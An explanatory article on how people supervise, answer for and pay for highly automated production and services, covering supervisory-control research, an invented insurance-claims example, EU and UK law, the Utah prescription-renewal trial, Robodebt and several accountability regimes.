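# Human supervision of highly automated production: who watches, who answers and who pays

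## What human supervisors do when machines do most of the production

Human supervision of highly automated production is the work that people still do when software or machines carry out most of the steps in making a product or running a service. People supervise steel mills with nobody on the floor and bank loan systems, and now also robotaxis, software that no person reads before release, and a shop run by an AI agent. Johann Laux, who studies the subject at the Oxford Internet Institute, defined human oversight in a 2026 podcast as the way people oversee automated systems while those systems are in use, which excludes testing before launch. He called the people who do this "the last line of defense" against the systems' mistakes. The term "human oversight" became common largely through the European Union's AI Act, which gives people the task of limiting risks to health, safety and fundamental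 rights from systems that the law classes as high-risk.

### Who watches, who answers and who pays

In this invented example, an insurer's automated claims service makes 100,000 decisions a day. The software reads each claim, compares it with the policy, and pays or refuses it. Ten supervisors work eight hours each. A supervisor here is a person who watches an automated service while it runs and can intervene in it. Together the ten have 80 hours a day, or just under three seconds per decision, so they can't read every claim.

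One afternoon an insurer's software wrongly refuses 400 claims for storm damage. The supervisors on duty are watching, and one of them may have the rising count of refusals on a screen. The insurer may have named its head of claims, who may be on a train at the time, as the accountable person, who must explain and answer for the service whether or not they watch it. The obvious candidates for liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, are two companies, the insurer and the provider. The insurer is the deployer because it uses an AI system to run its own service, and the provider is the company that developed and supplied that system.

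In a small business, the same person watches the work, answers for mistakes and pays for them. A baker who burns the bread was watching the oven, makes the apology and gives the refund. Large-scale automation separates these roles, so a good answer about one can be mistaken for an answer about all three. For example, a company can say that a human supervises every decision without saying who will explain a refusal to the customer or put it right.

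Responsibility is a separate, moral idea. A person is responsible if they had a duty to act and others can fairly praise or blame them for what they did. A supervisor who had three seconds for each claim may have been watching without being responsible in this sense. A company may also have to pay when no individual in it deserves blame.

### Three forms of supervision

In the strictest arrangement, a machine can act only after a person approves. People often call this having a "human in the loop". Laux's example is an AI system that looks at lung scans for signs of cancer, with a trained radiologist or oncologist checking its recommendation. The check comes before any treatment, so a mistake that the doctor catches does no harm, but the process can go no faster than the doctor. According to Laux, studies also find that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the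 loop, and if that human isn't effective, the trust is misplaced.

In supervision with power to intervene, or "human on the loop", the machine acts while a person stands ready to stop or correct it. In a supermarket's self-checkout area, for example, a dozen tills take payments at once while one assistant watches them all and walks over when a light flashes. One person can supervise many machines this way, but only if problems are rare enough and the person notices them in time.

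In review after the fact, a person checks what the machine has already done, as when a cardholder reads a monthly statement and disputes a wrong charge. This kind of review costs little and doesn't interrupt the machine's work. But it can't undo irreversible harm, so it suits card payments better than it suits a car's brakes.

A single service can use all three. The claims service might hold its largest refusals for a person's approval, let the rest through while someone monitors them, and have someone reread a sample of the previous day's decisions.

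### From remote handling to AI agents

The standard account of the supervisor's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called it "supervisory control". His *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces many of its roots to the handling of dangerous or distant objects. Around 1945 a team at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electrical links and closed-circuit television later let the operator sit much further away, but over long enough distances the signal takes time to arrive. Experiments in the 1960s, and then the Surveyor spacecraft on the moon, showed how badly this delay disrupts direct control. The operator has to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making another.

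Supervisory control was a way round the delay in controlling distant machines. The operator sends the machine a goal and some constraints, and the machine carries out the task using its own sensors and reports back on progress and difficulties. The name refers to the way a human supervisor directs a human subordinate. The same method works without the distance, as when an operator in a plant's control room sets a target temperature and leaves the controllers to open and close the valves. Sheridan also pointed out that one command station can supervise many machines, and most of the saving in labour depends on this.

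Supervisors do more than watch the machines. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The essay also lists ways automation can alienate the people who work with it, including the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility".

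An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as email, payments or code. Laux thinks agents move people from "in" the loop to "on" it, because the system now acts on its own recommendation. In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), including Laux, say they think being on the loop won't be enough either. They imagine the head of a research group who puts an agent in charge of her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, books meetings and turns down requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she is back to doing her own email. If she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she will miss the particular letter that gave a journalist an unpublished result. So, they argue, most of the supervision has to happen before and after the agent acts.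 Beforehand, she sets out rules and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

This argument about what good supervision would require is not backed by a trial showing that rules written in advance catch the harms that matter. However, Baum and colleagues do identify a real difference from the control room. Sheridan's framework developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. A gauge can show whether a steel strip is too thick, but not whether an email was tactless.

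### How few people a factory needs

Steelmaking gives an idea of how far staffing can fall. In February 2020 China Daily described two fully unmanned production lines, each 200 metres long, at the Shanghai works of Baosteel, a large Chinese steelmaker. Each line needed two or three workers for inspections, and four or five operators sat well apart in a space of more than 100 square metres. If one group of operators served both lines, the two lines needed between eight and eleven people in total. These figures date from the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the company had an extra reason to keep people apart, but it still kept some workers there. A Baosteel engineer told the paper that a one-second stoppage can cause huge losses for the mill, its suppliers and its customers.

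"Unmanned", then, describes the factory floor, and the people work elsewhere. Mysteel's *Baowu*, a trade-press account of a plant that may not contain the same lines, quotes an official of Baowu, Baosteel's parent group, telling visitors with some pride that "we do not have a single employee on the ground". People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes a "dark factory" belonging to an Ansteel mining company, where staff control the whole production process from a centre two kilometres away. The same article visits Shenyang Machine Tool at ten in the evening, when more than ten large machining centres are running in a nearly empty hall. A workshop head says that one person used to manage one or two machines at most, and that workers loaded and unloaded them by hand. He puts the gain in production efficiency at 50%, which is less than the empty hall might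 suggest, and the article gives no headcount for comparison.

Staffing can also fall relative to output without job cuts. Siemens's factory in Amberg, Bavaria, makes around 20 times what it did when it opened in 1989 with about the same number of workers, who now monitor and control production from computers attached to the machines, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. The article also warns that most factories are still far from "lights-out" production. In 2024 the world had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Some companies do expect to employ fewer people. Procter & Gamble says it plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

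Inspection seems to be the job people keep longest as production is automated. The Japanese robot maker FANUC machines robot parts in 13 groups of machines and robots that run for long hours with nobody present. When a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again, so a small failure doesn't stop the line. Yet FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the processes that are difficult to automate. At a Philips shaver line in the Netherlands, more than 120 robots assemble and inspect the product and a small quality team makes the final checks, according to Hannover Messe's *The last one turns off the lights*. That article, from the organiser of an industrial trade fair, adds that staff at such plants have often moved to other work, including quality control.

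### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written before most of these factories existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation leaves people with an odd mix of tasks. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be hard, and nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together. They mostly consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

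Operators need skill to take over, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge gives the example of bringing a chemical process to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

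Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over from an automated system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so a supervisor cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct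 and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that, in "perhaps the final irony," the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that bases its argument on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks, and it allows for exceptions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically and nobody has to take over. Operators also get enough practice through their normal work when alarms are frequent. The argument applies most strongly to systems that seldom fail and are expensive to stop.

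Only part of this applies to the invented claims service. Its supervisors don't need manual skill, and an unusual claim, unlike an overheating reactor, can usually wait until the next day. But the loss of knowledge is still a problem. Suppose the software settles the ordinary claims and passes on only those it can't, such as a house fire covered by two contradictory policies or a death abroad with half the papers missing. A supervisor who spent twenty years handling claims will have a fair idea what to do. Her successor, who joined after the software arrived, will have to handle these claims without ever having settled a simple one, such as a cracked windscreen.

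## Deciding what may run without a person's approval

Whoever sets up an automated service must first decide which of its actions need a person's approval. It makes sense to decide this separately for each action, because the same software can do very different things. An insurer's claims service, for example, pays for cracked windscreens and may also accuse a policyholder of fraud.

### Sorting the actions

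The insurer can start by listing everything the software can do that affects someone outside the company. For each action, the insurer asks how bad an error would be, whether it could undo the error, how soon anyone would notice, and whether a person would judge the case better than the software.

People can underestimate the harm from a software error if they picture a single case, because a faulty rule, unlike a tired clerk who misreads one policy, misreads every policy with the same clause until somebody stops it. The damage is roughly the harm from one error, multiplied by the number of errors a day and the number of days before anyone notices. Suppose the service makes 60,000 small payments a day and overpays 1% of them by €50. If someone compares the daily totals and spots the problem the next morning, the insurer has lost €30,000. If someone only finds it in the accounts after 90 days,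 the loss is €2.7 million.

How soon that happens depends largely on who has a reason to speak up. Claimants will often complain about being paid too little but usually keep quiet about being paid too much. Many people whose claims are wrongly refused will also say nothing, because they assume that the insurer knows its own policy. Some errors can't be fully reversed even when they are found. If the insurer pays a refused claim six months late, the family may already have spent the winter under a leaking roof.

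People help most when they can find out something the software can't, for example by phoning the claimant, or when the case requires judgement, such as deciding whether a storm or years of neglect made a roof collapse. A person who has the same information as the software, but less time and a hazier knowledge of the policy, adds little except delay. Designers often don't ask whether a person would do better, because the answer seems obvious.

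For the claims service, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Harm from an error | Can the insurer undo it? | Who notices? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | A small loss to the insurer | Rarely worth the trouble | The insurer, from daily totals | Runs unattended, with a cap on each day's total |
| Large payment | A large loss to the insurer | Only if the money is still there | An auditor, perhaps months later | A person approves it |
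| Refusal | A claimant goes without money they need | Yes, but not the hardship meanwhile | The claimant, if they think to object | Runs unattended only on clear-cut grounds |
| Fraud accusation | A claimant may lose their cover and their good name | Hardly | The claimant, whom the insurer may not believe | A person investigates and decides |

Refusals are the hardest decisions to classify. Software can check that a policy expired before the storm as well as anyone can, but a refusal for "wear and tear" needs someone to look at the photographs. Fraud has a similar dividing line, because flagging an odd pattern for investigation is much milder than accusing someone. But a flag that holds up payment for four months amounts to a refusal, and the insurer should classify it as one.

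Staffing limits how many decisions can require a person's approval. At ten minutes a case, the ten supervisors' 80 hours allow 480 approvals a day, less than half of 1% of the decisions. If the service refuses 5,000 claims a day and the insurer wants a person to approve each refusal, the insurer needs more than 100 people for refusals alone. It therefore has to set the threshold for a "large" payment high enough to leave time for doubtful refusals and suspected frauds, or hire more staff. The worst choice would be to keep a long list of required approvals and let the supervisors approve cases without examining them.

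### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets some limits on what may run without a person's approval, but its human oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. The rules divide the work between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot signs that something is wrong, interpret the output correctly, and override or ignore it. They also need a stop button or an equivalent. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

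Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with an excellent override button, and the deployer could still breach Article 26 by assigning an operator who isn't allowed to use it.

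Neither article generally requires a person's approval before a system acts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, supervision by someone who can intervene may be enough if it suits the risk.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products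 such as medical devices and toys. Most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in factory machinery, which will come under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead.

The delay will last longer for some systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it could therefore run it for years without these duties.

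Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to the invented claims service, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the handling of storm-damage claims. They may not apply to many AI agents either. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also think the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

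### When a human decision counts as automated

For the claims service, the tighter limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing an insurance claim very likely qualifies. Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, which an injury claim would usually involve.

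So even here the law doesn't require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. If the insurer can rely on one of the exceptions, its software may refuse a claim and a person may reconsider it afterwards.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an insurer to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each refusal. In the case before it, a bank had turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step had counted, the applicant could not have got an explanation,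 since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court set no percentage above which reliance counts as "strong". Even so, its reasoning puts the insurer at risk if its supervisors confirm 99 out of 100 refusals. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A supervisor with three seconds per claim would struggle to meet that standard.

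Article 22 may soon change, but it had not as of early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it in a second bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have shared this concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to national delegations, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

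The compromise would still loosen the contract exception. Companies and regulators have disagreed about whether an automated decision can be "necessary" if a person could have made it instead. Under a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. That would help the insurer a good deal, since people have long handled claims. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their negotiating position in October, but talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own.

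### Releasing a service in stages

An organisation often can't answer the four questions before it has run the service, because it doesn't know how often the software goes wrong. One solution is to have a person approve everything at first and relax that requirement as evidence comes in.

In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI system, on a trial basis, to renew prescriptions, which normally takes a clinician. The system asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, checks for warning signs, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory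 Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change anyone's treatment.

Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes three phases in the 12-month trial. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. In the last phase, they no longer review every case. According to Medical Economics (2026), the first phase instead covers 250 renewal decisions in each class of drug, which would make it much longer.

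In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget adds that the system passed the other 28% to a doctor. The AI therefore recommended a renewal that the doctor did not endorse in six or seven of every hundred requests. The 91% figure warrants some caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review. The trial was still in its first phase, with doctors approving renewals beforehand, when Fierce Healthcare reported these results, which were published in May.

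The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the programme's launch had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). There was also a dispute about what information the AI needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the trial conditional on access to each patient's health record. It compares the information available to the AI with what American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That seems the right comparison for deciding whether a person would judge better, because the alternative to the AI is a busy clinic rather than a doctor with a complete file and plenty of time.

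Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer of autonomous vehicles must test them with a safety driver on board, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Some of the rules took effect at once, and the department is phasing in others.

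Thresholds like these catch frequent errors and miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 did serious harm, a batch of 250 would have a 78% chance of containing no such case, and a batch of 1,250 would still have a 29% chance. Likewise, American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, so an average driver has about a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A car that crashed three times as often would still have about a 74% chance. The mileage shows that a vehicle is basically competent, but most of the evidence about rare crashes has to come from the safety case.

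### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency removed a human check while greatly increasing the number of cases it handled. For years its computers had compared what benefit claimants said they earned with their tax records. A mismatch didn't prove that anyone owed money, so staff investigated and could ask employers for payslips. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015 and moved online in 2016, the agency stopped investigating and instead wrote to claimants asking them to explain mismatches that were sometimes years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

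Averaging income over the year went wrong for anyone whose income varied. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so she appears to have claimed benefits dishonestly.

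The agency went from investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by the end of 2016. It didn't stage the release by sending a small batch first and checking whether those debts were real. Staff noticed the problem, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers that the debts were wrong. The scheme still continued until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging, shortly before a court declared one such debt unlawful.

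A Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The commission found that the proposal that went to cabinet left this out.

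The government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. It had to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and it paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme was meant to save money, but the Royal Commission put its net cost to the government at about A$565 million, excluding the 2025 settlement.

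The lack of a human check explains only part of this. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if an officer had approved every debt, and some officers did use it by hand in the early stages. Staff had mattered mainly because they got the payslips, so an approval step that only asked an officer to confirm the averaged figure would have prevented very little.

### The harm that approval can do

Requiring approval can also do harm, often to the people it is meant to protect. The case for the Utah trial is that patients struggle to get renewals because there are too few clinicians and appointments cost money. The safeguard harms a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a signature. If doctors agree with 91 of every 100 recommended renewals, 91 patients wait for a signature they were going to get anyway so that a doctor can look again at the other nine. This may well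 be justified if the nine include a dangerous combination of drugs and the wait is an hour, but it is much harder to justify if the doctors' objections are minor and the wait is a week.

Approval can also create the misplaced trust that Laux described. If an insurer advertises human approval of every refusal but its reviewers spend three seconds on each, its customers may be worse off than if it admitted that the refusals were automatic and gave them a phone number to call. They would then at least know that nobody had read their file.

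But a slow human step limits how fast errors can pile up, even if the human is no better than the machine. Australia's welfare agency could not have pursued 20,000 people a week if officers still had to ring employers about each one. A cap on the number of letters would have had the same effect at almost no cost, and the agency could have raised it as it checked more of the debts. For actions that software handles about as well as people do, a cap like this is probably better than requiring a person's approval. Fraud accusations are different, because the claimant may have an explanation that only a person would think to ask for.

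## Naming the people who answer for the service

Once the insurer has decided what its claims software may do alone, it needs people to answer for the service. Almost any automated service involves five duties: setting the limits within which the software acts, monitoring it, stopping it, correcting the harm it has done, and reporting what happened. Giving all five to one senior person rarely works. The head of claims doesn't have time to watch a screen all day, and the supervisor who does that job has no authority to rewrite the company's policy on refusals.

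The insurer has to divide the duties, and this can go wrong in two ways. A duty may have no owner, meaning no single person who must see that it gets done. Or the owner may lack the login, money, staff or permission to do it. An organisation chart will reveal the first problem but not the second, such as when the person named needs two other people's consent before acting.

Regulators in medicine, banking and law already require a named person to answer for the service, but they differ considerably on who that person should be and what power the role carries.

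### The Qualified Person

A drug company can't sell a batch of medicine in the EU until a Qualified Person has certified it. This is an individual, typically a pharmacist or chemist, with the degree and practical experience that EU law requires. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the guidance on batch release, allows an uncertified batch to leave the factory only under quarantine, for another approved site. However automated the production line is, the Qualified Person can therefore keep a batch off the market by not certifying it.

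One person can't check millions of tablets, so the guidance separates what the Qualified Person must do personally from what they may delegate. The personal duties are few and rather clerical. The Qualified Person must make sure that the factory's licence permits the certification, that any extra national requirements are met, and that the certification goes into a register. They may delegate another 21 matters, including supplier audits, test results and staff training, to trained staff or outside firms. They must still ensure that all of this happens, and they need continuing assurance that their reliance on the company's quality system is "well founded".

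The guidance also allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch whose production departed slightly from plan, after a thorough investigation, if the medicine meets its registered specifications and any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. A Qualified Person who neglects these duties can face disciplinary proceedings, and EU law allows member states to suspend them as soon as proceedings begin. The company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps the ultimate responsibility for the medicine, even after the Qualified Person has certified it.

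An insurer could copy this for its refusals. The software would hold each day's 5,000 refusals overnight and send them only after a named person had looked at the totals, read a sample and released the batch. Claimants would hear a day later, which is acceptable if the alternative is sending several hundred wrong letters.

### TSB's chief information officer

The UK's Senior Managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and the firm files a written statement of that person's responsibilities. The regime also has a category for executives who run an important area outside the standard roles, which helps prevent gaps. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure their part of the business follows the rules, and regulators can fine or ban those who don't. The regime gives them no special power to stop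 anything, so they depend on the authority that comes with the job.

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved its computer systems from its former owner's platform to a new one in April 2018. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, built the new platform, and Abarca was responsible for managing TSB's relationship with SABIS. According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, SABIS sent a letter on 5 April expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of four critical subcontractors had not yet confirmed in writing that it was ready. On 17 April Abarca assured TSB's board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon,"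 but the board's papers didn't include the letter.

The move took place that weekend. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB didn't fully resolve it until December.

The regulator set Abarca's fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled early. His main failing was that he relied too heavily on SABIS's assurance without investigating or challenging it. The regulator didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless, but it wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". TSB had to pay its two regulators £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

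A company that buys an AI system can easily repeat Abarca's mistake. Its provider will gladly write a letter saying the software is ready, and the head of claims may be tempted to pass that assurance on to the board. The TSB case suggests she should at least ask which tests the provider has finished, read the results, and show the board the letter with its caveats.

Abarca was held responsible for an assurance he had personally given. The law firm Macfarlanes noted after the fine that it was still unclear whether regulators would also hold senior managers liable for their subordinates' failings. There were 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The TSB fine came five years after the failure, and such a long delay weakens the deterrent effect of punishment.

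### United States v. Park

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, prosecutors can charge an executive whose job gave them the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even if they took no part in it and didn't intend it. This liability doesn't depend on anyone having been named in advance.

The leading case is *United States v. Park*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and found more evidence of them in Baltimore in 1972. Park said that he had consulted his legal vice president, who told him the Baltimore manager was dealing with it, and that he didn't see what more he could usefully have done. The court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine.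 He had the authority to fix the problem, and the trouble in Philadelphia had already given him reason to doubt the people he was relying on.

Later defendants have fared worse. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in prison each after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

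The doctrine ties accountability to power more tightly than the British regime does. An executive can raise the defence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Its weakness is that nobody has to work out who holds that power until something has gone wrong. American courts have applied the doctrine mainly to food, medicines and some environmental offences, so an insurance executive has little to fear from it directly.

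### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software reads the invoice, writes to the debtor, and can prepare the documents for a small claims court case.

The regulator treated Garfield as a law firm rather than creating a new kind of licence for the software, and said that named solicitors would be accountable for everything the system produced and for anything that went wrong. The firm had to show how it would check the quality of the work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system takes no step without the client's approval, and it may not suggest case law, an area where language models are prone to inventing precedents. Solicitors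 can withhold work they think is wrong. Solicitors who neglect their duties risk a fine or, in the worst cases, losing their right to practise. The firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other law firm.

Small debt claims are a good place to try this because the documents are fairly standard and the sums are limited. One of the founders, former City litigator Philip Young, said around the time of the launch that he was checking all the output but expected to move to checking samples. After that change, a named solicitor will answer for letters that no solicitor has read. The Qualified Person is in much the same position with tablets, but can rely on a long list of prescribed checks when signing.

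### Cars without drivers

Driverless cars raised the problem more clearly, because traffic law had always had a driver to blame. Germany changed its law in 2021, and Japan's changes took effect in 2023. Britain passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but most of it isn't in force yet.

| | Germany | Japan | Great Britain, under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | A person who acts as "technical supervision"; the vehicle's keeper must see that someone does this | A supervisor of automated operation, appointed by the company with the permit | An authorised self-driving entity and a licensed operator, both normally companies |
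| What must they do? | Assess manoeuvres that the car proposes, act on fault signals, and contact passengers if the car stops itself | Monitor from the car or remotely, and see that help comes after a crash | The entity keeps the car fit to drive itself safely and legally; the operator detects and deals with problems on a journey |
| What can they stop? | The car's self-driving function | The automated journey, which they must end if the remote monitoring equipment fails | Their own vehicles; the government can also suspend the authorisation |
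| What happens if they fail? | They are liable for their own negligence, and the keeper's insurance must cover them | They can face prosecution for ignoring duties after a crash; the authorities can suspend the company's permit | Fines and suspension or loss of the authorisation or licence; prosecution for misleading the government about safety |

German and Japanese law both start with the remote supervisor, who isn't expected to drive. In Germany, the supervisor doesn't have to watch each car continuously, because the car must detect its own limits, put itself in a safe state and signal for help. The supervisor must have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Japan's rule about failed equipment is sensible, since a remote supervisor can't supervise without the picture.

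The British Act first makes companies responsible. The authorised entity answers for how the car drives, and the operator answers for what happens on the journey, such as a breakdown in a tunnel. One company could hold both roles, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). If two companies hold them, they will need to agree on how to tell a software fault from a badly handled journey.

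Under the British scheme, individuals can be liable for the information that companies give the government. The government may require a company to nominate a person responsible for that information, and the person must consent to the nomination. If the company commits an offence by giving false safety information or withholding information it has to provide, the nominated person commits it too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it also commits it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years for the aggravated offence, which applies if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

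The nominated person answers for the company's honesty with regulators rather than for the crash itself. Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them about their own software, so the threat of prison is reasonable here. But the Act doesn't guarantee the nominated person access to the engineers' data or the power to delay a filing, although the detailed regulations might. Anyone offered the role would be wise to get both in writing before consenting.

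Britain can't yet authorise a vehicle under the Act, which first requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft when Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) appeared in July, and the consultation on it ran until 9 September. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) puts full implementation in late 2027 at the earliest.

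Some parts started sooner. The offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The section on permits for driverless taxis and buses took effect on 15 May, but without its civil penalties for breaking the permit rules. Restrictions on advertising a car as "self-driving" start on 7 January 2027.

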